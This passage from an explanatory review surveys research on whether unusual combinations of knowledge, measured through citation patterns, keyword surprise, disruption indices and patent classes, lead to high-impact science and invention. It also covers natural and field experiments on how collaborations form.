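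The two baselines also suit different questions. A pair that is rare within immunology may still join two neighbouring topics, so someone interested in distant fields has a reason to prefer the wider comparison. Bradley and colleagues show that the claim of a single recipe for high-impact science depends on the choice of baseline. The original four researchers had published both of their follow-ups before this study appeared, so neither addresses it.

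Z-scores also tend to grow with the amount of data. If every count quadrupled while citing habits stayed the same, the gap between observed and expected counts would quadruple, but the standard deviation would only about double, so z would roughly double. Growth of the database may therefore explain some of the steady rise in median z-scores from the 1950s to the 1990s, which Mukherjee and colleagues take as a sign that science is becoming more conventional.

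The pattern for science as a whole has held up well. In *The geography of novel and atypical research*, Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) reproduced the link between atypicality and impact in a third database, Microsoft Academic Graph, using almost 38 million papers. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) describes the same result in a fourth, OpenAlex. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the Web of Science, but these replications follow the original method, so they do not answer Bradley and colleagues' objection. The score is still used regularly. For instance, *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026) classifies a paper as novel if its 10th-percentile z-score is below zero.

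### Whether unusual references mean new ideas

In *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019) compared a revised version of the 2013 novelty score with expert opinion. They used papers from 2013 to 2015 and ratings from F1000Prime, a service on which biomedical scientists recommend papers and attach tags such as "new finding" or "confirmation". An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 7.47 per cent more "new finding" tags, and most of the other tags also varied with the score as expected. The score is therefore related to what experts recognise as new, but only weakly. A rival score, which counts only journal pairs that have never appeared together before, mostly failed the same test.

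Newer metrics compare the text of papers. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) test these metrics without first having to agree on which papers are novel. They keep one paper fixed, change the pool of other work it is compared with, and check whether its novelty score moves in the right direction. Their three axioms are that the score should fall when the pool covers more of the paper's content, rise when the pool becomes less relevant to it, and fall when the pool moves later in time. For example, adding an exact copy of the paper to the pool should lower its score.

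They applied these checks to papers from ten areas of AI research. Of the ten systems they examined, these five show the range:

- The metric of Yin and colleagues measures how far a paper is from the most similar one in the pool, using numerical encodings of the text.
- NovaScore uses a language model to compare papers claim by claim.
- The judge from AI Scientist, an automated research system, searches the literature and then decides whether an idea is new.
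- RAG-Novelty asks a language model to rate a paper after showing it similar ones.
- ARC, from another automated research system, looks for matching words.

The table gives the percentage of papers for which each score moved the right way. A score that did not move counts as a failure.

| Change to the pool | Yin | NovaScore | AI Scientist | RAG-Novelty | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | 100 | 73 | 70 | 28 | 100 |
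| Add a quarter of its claims, reworded | 66 | 43 | 50 | 24 | 2 |
| Switch to work from a distant field | 100 | 46 | 89 | 29 | 3 |
| Switch from the newest earlier work to later work | 42 | 31 | 40 | 17 | 2 |

No system did well throughout, and none reliably rated a paper as less novel when it was compared with work published after it. Liu and Zhai collected 197 real cases in which a conference reviewer had named an earlier work that undercut a paper's claim to be new. Adding that work to the comparison pool lowered the paper's score on Yin's metric, the best performer, only a quarter of the time.

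Liu and Zhai did not test the z-score, which uses no text. It would hardly detect duplication, because two papers published in the same year with the same reference list have the same score, even if one merely repeats the other.

They also found that expert ratings of novelty are hard to separate from judgements of quality. At a large machine-learning conference, they picked out papers that reviewers agreed were very high or very low in technical novelty, and this rating matched the decision to accept or reject the paper in 93.5 per cent of cases. Experts' tags on F1000Prime may have the same weakness. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, concluded that peer review is the only generally recognised way to assess novelty across disciplines.

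Citations are an imperfect measure of success, too. Jian Wang and colleagues found that novel papers often gain recognition late, so counting citations for only eight years may miss some successful ones. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to classify 15,322 articles from the journal *Nature Communications* by whether their theory, methods or results were new. Articles with only new results were more likely to reach the top 1 per cent by citations than articles that were new in all three ways. This could be because citations understate the value of more ambitious work, or because the classifier overestimated how new that work was.

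The unusual pairs in hit papers also do not usually lead to a lasting connection between journals. Mukherjee and colleagues followed the atypical pairs in hit papers from 1980 for the next 20 years. Some became conventional, but on average the pairs were still atypical in 2000.

### Who brought the references together

The 2013 study also offers evidence on whether one person has to know both fields. An atypical tail appeared in 36.1 per cent of papers by one author, 39.8 per cent of those by two, and 49.7 per cent of those by three or more. The larger teams were no less conventional in their typical pairs, and they were more likely to produce a hit at almost any mix of conventional and atypical pairs. Uzzi and colleagues suggest that teams can draw on more distant fields while keeping the depth of specialists, an ability that becomes more valuable as knowledge grows and each scientist knows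 a smaller share of it.

This gives some support to the view that specialists can make distant connections by working together. But more than a third of solo papers also had an atypical tail, and a reference list doesn't show who knew what. One widely read member of a team may have supplied all its unusual references, and a solo author may have learned of one from a colleague.

Some of the exchange between fields does not appear in the references. Tahamtan and Bornmann asked researchers who had written landmark papers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, where their ideas had come from. The interviewees described practical problems, discussions with colleagues and contact with other disciplines. They seemed to cite works more to put an idea in context than to record its origin. Authors may also deliberately make new work look familiar. Uzzi and colleagues give the example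 of Newton, who used his new calculus in developing his account of gravitation but presented the laws in the accepted language of geometry.

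## Surprising papers, slow recognition and authors from other fields

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, scored how surprising a paper's combination of keywords was (its contents) and, separately, how surprising its combination of cited journals and conferences was (its contexts). The two scores can differ because a paper can treat a familiar subject using literature from several fields, or an unusual subject using only the standard literature of one. Papers with surprising combinations of either kind were more likely to become hits, and so were papers whose authors published far from their own field.

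### Predicting next year's combinations

Uzzi and colleagues compared real papers with shuffled ones. Shi and Evans instead built a model that uses everything published up to a given year to predict which combinations will appear the following year. A paper is surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability.

The model assigns each keyword a set of probabilities, θ, of belonging to each of several hidden groups, which turn out to resemble scientific fields. It also gives each keyword a salience, r, which reflects how heavily researchers use it. The expected number of papers with a combination h is:

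λ = Σ_d Π_i θ_id × Π_i r_i

Here d runs over the groups and i over the keywords in h. The first part of the formula is the chance that all the keywords belong to the same group. For example, if there are two groups, and two keywords have a 90 and an 80 per cent chance of belonging to the first, the chance that they share a group is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 per cent. If the second keyword had only a 10 per cent chance of belonging to the first group, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. A separate model treats journals in the same way. Both models handle a whole list at once, whereas the z-score handles only pairs.

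Shi and Evans used 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They scored only work published by 2000, including about 10 million of the biomedical papers, to leave time for citations. Given a real combination of biomedical keywords from the following year and a random one of the same size, the model rated the real one as more likely 98 per cent of the time. The test is easy because most random combinations make little sense, and the result does not mean that the model could forecast the next year's papers.

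They defined a hit as a paper in the top 10 per cent by citations for its year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising contexts were about four times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising contents about twice as likely. Papers with the most surprising combinations of both were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits.

Shi and Evans divided papers into 30 equal groups on each surprise score. The two scores are almost uncorrelated, so only about one paper in 900 falls in the top group on both. These papers become hits at five times the usual rate, but they are so rare that they make up only about 0.6 per cent of all hits. The chance of a hit rises steadily with surprise, so moderately surprising papers also have an advantage, but a smaller one.

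A 1997 article on a program for searching protein and DNA databases, one of the most cited papers of all time, was in the 97th percentile for surprising contexts but only the 15th for surprising contents. The program drew on computing and biology, and biologists could use it without learning how it worked.

Nobel-winning papers show the opposite pattern. Shi and Evans took the most cited paper of each laureate in physiology or medicine, and found high content novelty but below-average context novelty. They argue that this is because disciplines award the prizes and undervalue work that crosses their boundaries. Great discoveries may also often come from people who make new combinations within a literature they know well. The data fit both explanations, but if prizes are a better guide to breakthroughs than citations, this result counts against the idea that breakthroughs usually join distant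 fields.

### Authors who publish far from home

Shi and Evans also compared three ways in which a paper's authors can be unusual:

- Career novelty measures how improbable the set of journals is in which each author has published, averaged over the authors.
- Team novelty measures the same thing for all the authors' journals pooled together.
- Expedition novelty is the average distance between those journals and the one that published the paper.

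A lifelong physicist who publishes in a biology journal has low career novelty but high expedition novelty.

In biomedicine, the chance of a hit rose gradually with career and team novelty, and much faster with expedition novelty. Papers with the highest expedition novelty were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. High expedition novelty was associated with hits even when career and team novelty were low. This association was stronger in physics but absent in patents, where such expeditions are common.

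This result favours the specialist who moves into a new field over the person with broad knowledge, so it is evidence against the premise that joining distant knowledge requires a single system competent in both fields. The specialist contributes a method or a point of view, and researchers in the new field supply the problem and can judge the answer. By analogy, a specialist AI system could be useful in a distant field if someone there saw what it was good for. But the specialist must know enough about the new field to choose a problem that matters and satisfy its reviewers. Publication records don't show how much knowledge that takes, because a physicist with no biology papers may have been reading biology for years.

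The three measures are also hard to compare fairly, because the career and team scores partly reflect how much people have published and how large the team is. Both scores come from multiplying probabilities across journals, so an additional journal can never lower them.

Expedition novelty is an average, so it avoids this problem, but it can overstate the distance to general journals. Suppose there are ten hidden groups and *Nature* belongs equally to all of them. Its distance from a journal devoted entirely to immunology is then 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. An immunologist who publishes in *Nature* therefore seems to have travelled far, even though immunologists read it too. *Nature* papers also tend to get many citations, which could explain some of the 3.5-fold difference.

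Research on scientists who change subject seems to point the other way. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the journals that researchers cite in a new paper with those they cited before. The study covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, according to Nature Asia's summary. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the harder their papers were to publish, the fewer citations the papers received, and the less often they reached the top 5 per cent. Hill and colleagues found this penalty across fields, career stages and patterns of collaboration. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee thought they had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough and suggested the timing of rewards as an alternative explanation.

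The two findings may be compatible, because expedition novelty depends on where authors publish, while a pivot depends on what they cite. A statistician who applies familiar methods to a medical problem might score high on the first measure and low on the second. Perhaps moving into another field helps researchers who keep using what they already know and hurts those who have to start again. Testing this would require applying both measures to the same papers.

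*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral programmes were less likely to admit applicants who were changing discipline. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to have exceptional publication or citation records.

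### Slow recognition, mostly from other fields

Citations also depend on who notices a paper, and when. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, analysed all 2001 research articles in the Web of Science. They counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. A new pair counted for more if the two journals were usually cited alongside different sets of journals. Later papers also had to reuse the pair within three years, which excludes many accidental pairs but makes the definition depend partly on hindsight.

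The most novel papers had more variable citation counts than other papers. They were more likely to reach the top 1 per cent in the long run, but less likely to be among the top-cited papers over a short period. They received more citations from outside their field than other papers did, but not more from within it. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors (average citations per article) than expected.

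The greater variability fits the assumption in search models that distant combinations have a wider spread of outcomes. But Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, point out that groups with higher averages generally also vary more. The long-run excess in the top 1 per cent is better evidence that unusual combinations are sometimes very successful.

Evaluators could easily miss these successes. A committee from the author's own field that judged a paper after three years would not see its later citations or its recognition in other fields. If an AI system proposed distant connections, users who all came from one field would have the same difficulty recognizing their value.

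### How journals treat unusual manuscripts

Wang and colleagues concluded that science policy may be biased against novel research. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues tested one possible source of this bias in *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), using confidential records of 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals. Two were the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and the rest covered the physical sciences. The team measured novelty by the 10th-percentile z-score, as Uzzi and colleagues had.

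The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, compared with an average acceptance rate of 32 per cent. Conventionality helped more, with a difference of 19.9 points, although it was a disadvantage at *Cell*. Peer reviewers did not mark novel work down. Among manuscripts with equally positive reviews, editors favoured the more novel ones, by 7 points overall and by 18.1 at *Cell*.

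Citing a wide range of journals had the opposite effect. Acceptance rates were about 4.6 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the number of different journals a manuscript cited relative to the length of its reference list. Editors seem to prefer an unusual connection to a wide range of sources.

Teplitskiy and colleagues usually had to calculate novelty from the published version of a manuscript, so they left out rejected manuscripts they could not trace to another journal. At *Cell*, these were about half of all rejections. If the missing manuscripts were unusually novel, the study would overestimate the preference for novelty. However, novelty also predicted acceptance in a smaller set of *Cell* submissions for which they had the original manuscripts.

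More novel papers also tend to wait longer at journals, according to *higher novelty longer handling process evidence from 700 thousand of publications* (Information Matters, 2022), an essay on research by Liang, Mao and Li.

Grant committees may be harsher on novel work than journal reviewers are. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) examines expert reviews of medical research proposals, and Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a seed-grant competition in which very novel proposals did worse than moderately novel ones. Gross and Bergstrom model how unbiased reviewers could treat grants and papers differently. Reviewers initially doubt a surprising idea, by definition, and a finished paper has results that can persuade them, while a grant proposal does not.

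### Atypical papers and disruptive papers

Citation counts do not distinguish a paper that replaces earlier work from one that extends it. Researchers have tried to do so with a disruption index. It divides later papers into those that cite the paper but none of its references (n_i), those that cite both (n_j), and those that cite only the references (n_k):

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

If these numbers are 60, 10 and 30, D is 0.5. A positive score means later researchers mostly cite the paper without its predecessors.

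Lin, Evans and Wu (2022), in *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, found that 61 per cent of highly atypical papers were disruptive, compared with 36 per cent of conventional ones. In a highly atypical paper, even the typical pair of cited journals is rarer than chance would predict. Disruption scores took about ten years to settle. But highly atypical papers made up only 2.3 per cent of the total, and across all papers the correlation between conventionality and disruption was just −0.05.

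Two of the three, Lin and Wu, have since revised their interpretation. Their 2022 study used the median z-score, which describes a paper's ordinary pairs. With Linzhuo Li, they later used the 10th percentile instead, on about 40 million papers, and found that papers that were more atypical were less disruptive across disciplines, periods and team sizes. Both results could be right, because a paper that largely abandons the usual literature may start a new direction, while one that adds a few foreign references to a standard list may mostly extend existing work.

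Li and colleagues argue that breakthroughs usually displace a dominant idea that does the same job, so they tend to come from within a field. In their analysis, all ten landmark breakthroughs nominated by scientists they surveyed displaced an idea from the same field. Among highly disruptive papers with over 100 citations, 52 per cent shared a subfield with their most-cited reference, against 1.4 per cent expected at random. However, papers generally tend to cite their own field, so random assignment is a weak baseline. Nearly half of the disruptive papers also shared no subfield with the work they supposedly displaced.

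They also compared 3,382 preprints with their published versions and found that papers whose references became more atypical tended to become less disruptive. This comparison keeps the authors and topic the same. But authors often add references when they revise, and each one is another earlier work that later papers might cite. For the same set of later papers, a longer reference list can only lower a positive D or leave it unchanged, so the added references alone may explain some of the drop.

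The two studies use Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which has a D of 0.96, to support different views. Lin and colleagues emphasise that it cited journals from distant fields, including geophysics and chemical physics. Li and colleagues emphasise that it displaced a rival model of DNA by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. These claims are compatible, because a discovery can use distant knowledge and still replace an earlier answer to a central question in its own field.

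Li and colleagues give a stronger counterexample, Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers, which founded much of computer science. All seven of its references were standard works in mathematics and logic. Even these references may omit some of what Turing drew on, because he based his imaginary machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, which he had no need to cite.

### Projects missing from the record

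Most of these studies start from published work. Suppose 1,000 teams try familiar combinations and 1,000 try surprising ones, and each group produces 100 hits. If all the familiar projects lead to papers but only 250 of the surprising ones do, the hit rate among published papers is 10 per cent for familiar combinations and 40 per cent for surprising ones. The published record would show a fourfold advantage for surprising combinations, although a team starting out had the same chance of a hit either way.

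Shi and Evans acknowledge that they could study only papers that passed peer review. They expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on how much scepticism novel work has to overcome. Teplitskiy and colleagues' results suggest that journals may not be the main filter. Many projects end earlier, when an experiment fails or a funder rejects the proposal. Researchers abandon between a third and a half of these rejected proposals.

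Scientists who write surprising papers may also differ from their peers. Able or well-funded scientists can take more risks, and their reputations may help them publish outside their own field. They might have produced as many hits with familiar combinations. Shi and Evans therefore call for experiments to test whether expeditions into other fields cause breakthroughs.

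## Patents that join distant technologies

Among inventions patented in the US, unfamiliar combinations of technologies tend to be less useful than familiar ones, but their usefulness varies more. Two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether the most novel inventions draw on distant technologies, largely because they define novelty differently.

### What patents record

Examiners at the US Patent Office give every patent one or more codes that describe what is new about it. In the system these studies use, each code consists of a class and a subclass. In code 505/160, for example, 505 means superconductor technology and 160 means its use above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. Researchers treat classes or codes as components, and a patent with several codes as a combination. The codes leave out parts of an invention that are not new. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent covers a method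 of controlling a flying machine, so an examiner would have no reason to give it a code for engines.

Patents also cite earlier patents, which helps establish what the inventor can claim as new. The classes of the cited patents suggest what an invention draws on, and researchers estimate its usefulness by counting the later patents that cite it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation* (Kaplan and Vakili, 2015) lists studies that found a correlation between later citations and economic value, judged by experts' estimates, renewal fees or stock prices. But the correlation is noisy, and a patent with broad claims may be cited often without containing a very new idea.

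Citations are a poor guide to what inventors knew. *Exploring Uncharted Territory* (Kneeland, Schilling and Aharonson, 2020) reports that examiners add roughly 40 per cent of the citations to earlier patents. An inventor may therefore never have seen the distant patent that makes an invention look wide-ranging. Knowledge can also spread without leaving a citation. Kaplan and Vakili mention ethnographic research on nanotechnology, which found that swapping students and materials spread knowledge more than citations indicate. Patent data also omit inventions that companies keep secret and those that fail before anyone applies for a patent.

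### New combinations of old components

In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) counted the technology codes on US patents from 1790 to 2010. They found that 77 per cent of patents had at least two. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12 per cent. About 60 per cent of patents had a set of codes that no earlier patent had, and this share hardly changed in almost two centuries.

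New codes, by contrast, became rare. Of the roughly 161,000 codes in the current system, about 150,000 appear on patents from before the end of the nineteenth century. This is partly because the Patent Office adds each new code to any earlier patents that fit, so a code created in the 1980s can have its first patent in the 1880s. Two members of the team, Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, reached a similar conclusion in *Identifying the Sources of Technological Novelty in the Process of Invention* (2015), which separates inventions that introduce a technology from those that combine or refine existing ones.

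Invention therefore mostly combines existing components, but these need not be distant. The 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs, and a patent's set of codes can be new because just one of them differs slightly from those on an earlier patent. In the 2014 preprint of the same paper, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues found that about half of the patents with several codes stayed within a single class before 1930. That share fell to about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War and had returned to about half by the time they wrote. The patent on recombinant DNA, the technique for splicing genes together, has 24 codes, 20 of them in one class. It counts as a broad combination only because of the other four, just as a mostly conventional paper can contain a few atypical combinations.

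### Familiar and unfamiliar combinations

In *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (2001), Lee Fleming tested whether unfamiliar combinations make the value of an invention harder to predict. He took US patents granted in 1990 and counted later citations to each.

Fleming measured familiarity by how often earlier inventors had used a patent's subclasses, and gave recent uses more weight. Kaplan and Vakili reproduce his formula. For patent i and subclass j, it is:

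I_ij = Σ_k e^(−(t_i − t_k)/5)

Here k runs over the earlier patents in that subclass, and t is the application date in years. A use at the same date counts as 1, one five years earlier as 0.37, and one ten years earlier as 0.14, so three patents of these ages give a familiarity of about 1.5. The familiarity of a patent's components is the average over its subclasses. For the familiarity of the combination, Fleming applied the same weights to earlier patents with exactly the same set of subclasses. He also counted those patents without weights, because inventors may exhaust a combination they have used many times.

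He then needed a statistical model that separates the average number of citations from the spread. A common choice for counts of this kind is the negative binomial model, in which:

variance = μ + αμ²

where μ is the expected number of citations and α is the dispersion, or extra spread. The usual version gives every patent the same α, so patents with a lower average must also vary less. Fleming let familiarity affect both the average and the dispersion, and found that unfamiliar combinations received fewer citations on average but varied more.

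Suppose familiar combinations average five citations with an α of 0.5, while unfamiliar ones average four with an α of 1. About 0.8 per cent of the familiar combinations would reach 20 citations, compared with 1.2 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Li, Lin and Wu objected, about novel papers, that groups with higher averages generally vary more. That objection does not apply to Fleming's finding, because the more variable group of patents has the lower average.

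Kaplan and Vakili later applied these measures to patents on carbon nanotubes and related molecules. Patents whose components were twice as familiar received about 5 per cent more citations. For combinations, their estimates were positive for recent use and negative for accumulated use, as Fleming expected, but too imprecise to be conclusive.

An unfamiliar combination may join closely related technologies, such as two subclasses of the same class that have never appeared together. Inventors may also routinely combine subclasses from very different classes. Fleming's result supports the idea that untried combinations are risky, whether or not they join distant technologies.

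### New ideas from narrow search

Kaplan and Vakili tested two theories of creativity. According to one, people who know a single field deeply get stuck in its habits and need knowledge from elsewhere. According to the other, only people with deep knowledge of a field can see where its assumptions fail. Kaplan and Vakili looked for new ideas in the wording of patents because citations measure usefulness better than novelty.

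They collected 2,826 US patents on carbon nanotubes and fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to identify 100 topics in the patents' abstracts. They counted a patent as opening a topic if the topic made up more than a fifth of its abstract and its inventors applied for it within 12 months of the topic's first appearance. Three nanotechnology researchers helped choose the threshold. After patents with identical abstracts were merged, 2,384 inventions remained, and 189 of them had opened a topic.

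To measure distance, they compared an invention's three-digit class number with those of the patents it cited. A citation scored 0 if the classes were the same, 0.33 if only the first two digits matched, 0.66 if only the first digit matched, and 1 otherwise. They also measured diversity, which is higher when the cited patents are spread over more classes. Before a correction for inventions that cite few patents, diversity is 0.5 when citations are divided equally between two classes and 0.75 when they are divided equally among four.

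The inventions that opened topics drew on nearer and less varied sources than the others did. Their average distance was 0.37, against 0.41 for the rest, and their average diversity was 0.68, against 0.74. In the pair's statistical model, an invention with an average chance of opening a topic (about 8 per cent) would have only about a 6 per cent chance if its distance were one standard deviation greater.

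Inventions that opened topics were also more useful, averaging 22 citations in five years compared with 13 for the others. Distance by itself was associated with more citations, but also with a lower chance of opening a topic, and the two effects on citations roughly cancelled out. Only 20 of the 189 inventions that opened topics were among the 5 per cent most cited.

The measure of distance is crude, placing superconductors (class 505) nearer to drugs (514) than to digital logic circuits (326). It may also miss the combination that made an invention new. The 100 topics include batteries, plasma display panels and reinforced golf balls. The first inventor to put nanotubes in a golf ball would have joined two distant fields, but if the patent cited only other golf ball patents, Kaplan and Vakili would have counted it as narrow search. Some topics that seem to come from deep knowledge of one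 field may therefore have come from using nanotubes in another.

### Patents far from all others

Kneeland and colleagues looked for inventions unlike anything before them. They described each patent by which of 9,864 main subclasses it belonged to, and called it an outlier if it differed from every existing patent by at least two subclasses. Of the 1.54 million patents applied for between 1990 and 2000 and later granted, 120,957 (7.9 per cent) were outliers. Outliers received 20.8 citations on average, compared with 17.0 for other patents.

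The breadth of an inventor or team was the number of fields, out of 38, in which they had patented over the previous ten years. Those with average breadth had a 6.7 per cent chance of producing an outlier, and those with ten more fields had a 16.2 per cent chance. A larger total number of earlier patents was associated with a lower chance, so inventors with many patents in few fields were the least likely to produce outliers.

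This seems to contradict Kaplan and Vakili, but Kneeland and colleagues think both results could be right. Kaplan and Vakili studied patent citations in a single area of technology, while Kneeland and colleagues studied inventors' experience in all areas. Inventors may use experience that never appears in their citations.

The two teams also defined novelty differently. An outlier is an unusual set of subclasses, so we would expect people who have worked in many fields to produce more of them. A wholly new idea that fits within one existing subclass cannot be an outlier, but it could open a topic if the inventor describes it in new words. Working in many fields therefore seems to help people make unusual combinations, but this doesn't show how often important ideas are unusual combinations.

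Outliers do not always come from joining fields. Kneeland and colleagues interviewed inventors of nine of the most remote outliers, and some had reached them through many small steps that nobody had patented. For example, a team at Nexia Biotechnologies that wanted to make spider silk in goats' milk worked first with cultured mammary cells, then with mice, and then with goats. Other inventors had reasoned from scientific theory. In the full set of patents, the odds of being an outlier were 1.36 times as high for university-owned patents as for others.

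### What investors pay for

*What Is the Price of Spanning Domain Boundaries?* (*Organization Science*, 2026) compares the technological impact of patents with their value to the companies that own them. It covers 1.57 million patents granted between 1986 and 2015, and estimates each patent's value from movements in the company's share price when the patent was granted. A patent counts as distant recombination if it cites at least one patent from another class, and as local recombination if it cites at least one from its own class. The table gives the approximate difference in impact and value associated with each type of recombination, after adjusting for company, class, year and other characteristics.

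| Outcome | Cites another class | Cites its own class |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated market value | +1.1% | +1.5% |
| All later citations | +13% | +15% |
| Citations from other classes, years 1–3 | +11% | −4% |
| Citations from its own class, years 4–10 | −7% | +25% |

The researchers conclude that investors value distant recombination less than local recombination, even though distant recombination has more influence on other fields. But the difference in value is only about half a percentage point, and local recombination is also associated with slightly more citations overall.

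Distant recombination does better among the most successful patents. According to estimates in the study's appendix, a patent that would otherwise have a 1 per cent chance of being in the top 1 per cent of its class and year by citations has a chance of about 1.5 per cent if it cites another class, and about 1.2 per cent if it cites its own. For the top 1 per cent by market value, the chance is a little under 1.2 per cent if it cites another class, and unchanged if it cites its own.

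The degree of distance matters too. A patent that cites another class has about a 1.7 per cent chance of becoming a breakthrough if that class has weak citation links with the patent's own, but less than a 1.1 per cent chance if the links are strong. Although most patents with distant citations do not become breakthroughs, this is good evidence for the first premise of the argument for general AI, that high-impact work often joins distant knowledge.

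A patent that cites many others is more likely to cite at least one from another class, which could explain some of these differences. When the researchers instead used the share of citations to other classes, and adjusted for the total number of citations, the association with market value became negative. A patent that cited only other classes was worth about 0.8 per cent less than one that cited only its own. A few distant sources may help an invention that otherwise builds on its own field, but relying on them entirely does not.

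The researchers suggest that investors find distant combinations hard to evaluate, and that companies find it hard to capture the profits. Patent renewals support the second explanation. Companies must pay fees to keep a patent in force, and presumably understand their own inventions better than investors do. Among patents with similar market values, the odds of renewal in the fourth year were 20 per cent higher for those that cited their own class, but only 4 per cent higher for those that cited another. Other companies may get much of the benefit from distant combinations, which would give the inventors' employers too little reason to pursue them.

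### Lone inventors and teams

In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010), Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming compared individuals with teams across more than half a million patents. Lone inventors produced more very poor inventions and fewer highly cited ones, whereas greater risk-taking might be expected to produce more of both. Singh and Fleming argue that a team has more knowledge to combine and is better at weeding out bad ideas. The varied experience of team members accounted for part of the teams' advantage, although it did more to prevent poor inventions than to create breakthroughs.

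In *Superman or the Fantastic Four?* (2006), Alva Taylor and Henrich Greve studied comic books and found that individuals with experience of several genres combined it more effectively than teams with similarly varied experience. They measured a comic's value by the prices collectors paid, and its creators' knowledge by the genres in which they had worked. One person can use an idea without first explaining it to anyone else. But a comics writer can learn a new genre much faster than a chemist can learn electronics, so the result may not apply to science.

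Kneeland and colleagues compared individual and team breadth by counting the fields of a team's broadest member separately from any extra fields that teammates added. Three more fields for the broadest member raised the chance of an outlier by 30 per cent, and three more from teammates raised it by 21 per cent. Teammates' knowledge was a fairly good substitute for one person knowing it all. But teammates added an average of only 0.2 fields, so most of the differences in breadth between teams came from their broadest members.

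Even this breadth may come partly from teamwork. Kneeland and colleagues credited every inventor on a patent with its field, so a chemist who once helped with an electronics patent counts as having experience in electronics, even if someone else did all the electronics. Patent records don't show whether a person has mastered two fields or has worked closely with an expert in the second.

The camera pill, Kneeland and colleagues' example of distant recombination, involved this kind of collaboration. Gavriel Iddan, an engineer who worked on guided-missile optics for Israel's military, befriended a gastroenterologist, Eitan Scapa. Scapa taught him about the instruments doctors used to look inside the gut and their limitations. With Scapa's help, Iddan developed a camera small enough to swallow, which US regulators approved in 2001. He had to learn enough medicine to understand the problem, but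 far less than he would have needed to treat patients.

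## Field and natural experiments on bringing fields together

Scientists usually choose their own collaborators and subjects, so it is hard to tell from publication and patent records whether joining two fields makes research better. Some researchers therefore study changes that scientists did not choose, which affect whom they meet or how easily they can use another field's knowledge. In a field experiment, the investigators make such a change themselves in a real workplace, usually by lottery, while in a natural experiment they study one that has already happened.

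### Laboratories moved by asbestos

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) tests whether being neighbours causes labs to work together. It uses lab moves at the Jussieu campus in Paris, home to a large science university. The campus was full of asbestos, which France banned from public buildings after a 1996 report on its dangers. Over the next 17 years, a separate public body moved the labs in five waves, often at short notice and with little say for the scientists, many of whom ended up next to researchers they did not know.

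Even before the moves, labs in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as other pairs. But the university had largely housed labs by field, so neighbours already had more in common. Catalini therefore measured how each pair's collaboration changed after a move put both labs in one building, and subtracted the change over the same years among pairs that had not become neighbours. This method is called difference-in-differences. If joint work rose from 1 to 4 papers per hundred pairs among new neighbours, and from 1 to 2 among other pairs, the method would attribute two of the three extra papers to the move.

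The data covered 39,527 publications and 383 pairs of labs that became neighbours. Catalini found that moving into the same building made a pair of labs 3.5 times as likely to publish together in a given year. The increase began two years or more after the move. Joint publications did not rise before the move, as they might have if labs had arranged to sit near partners they already had in mind.

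Catalini also divided the pairs of labs by how many keywords their earlier papers shared. Becoming neighbours raised the yearly chance of joint work by 1.8 percentage points for the less similar pairs and by 0.6 points for the more similar ones. Catalini concludes that proximity mainly helps labs that would not otherwise have known about each other's work. This is plausible, since similar labs already meet at conferences, but the 1.2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

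When neighbours did publish together, their papers were 1.36 times as likely to be in the top quarter by citations. Fewer papers landed in the quarter just below, and there may have been more in the bottom quarter. This wider spread of results matches the assumption about distant combinations in search models, but Catalini thinks it also reflects the ease of working with someone nearby. Neighbours might pursue weaker ideas because trying them takes little effort, and work harder on the best ones.

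Labs separated by the moves seem to have kept collaborating about as often as before, though they produced fewer highly cited papers. Proximity may therefore matter most for finding a partner. Proximity also makes labs more alike. After five or more years as neighbours, labs were 20 per cent more similar in the references they cited, even excluding their joint papers, so they had lost some of the difference that made them useful to each other.

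### Ninety minutes at Harvard

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) randomized which potential grant applicants met in person. In 2012, Harvard Medical School offered $800,000 in grants for new clinical uses of advanced medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events. The team randomly divided each night's participants among four rooms, where they spent 90 minutes presenting posters of their ideas and viewing others'. All 402 participants later received a booklet with everyone's posters and contact details, so the only difference was whom they had met in person.

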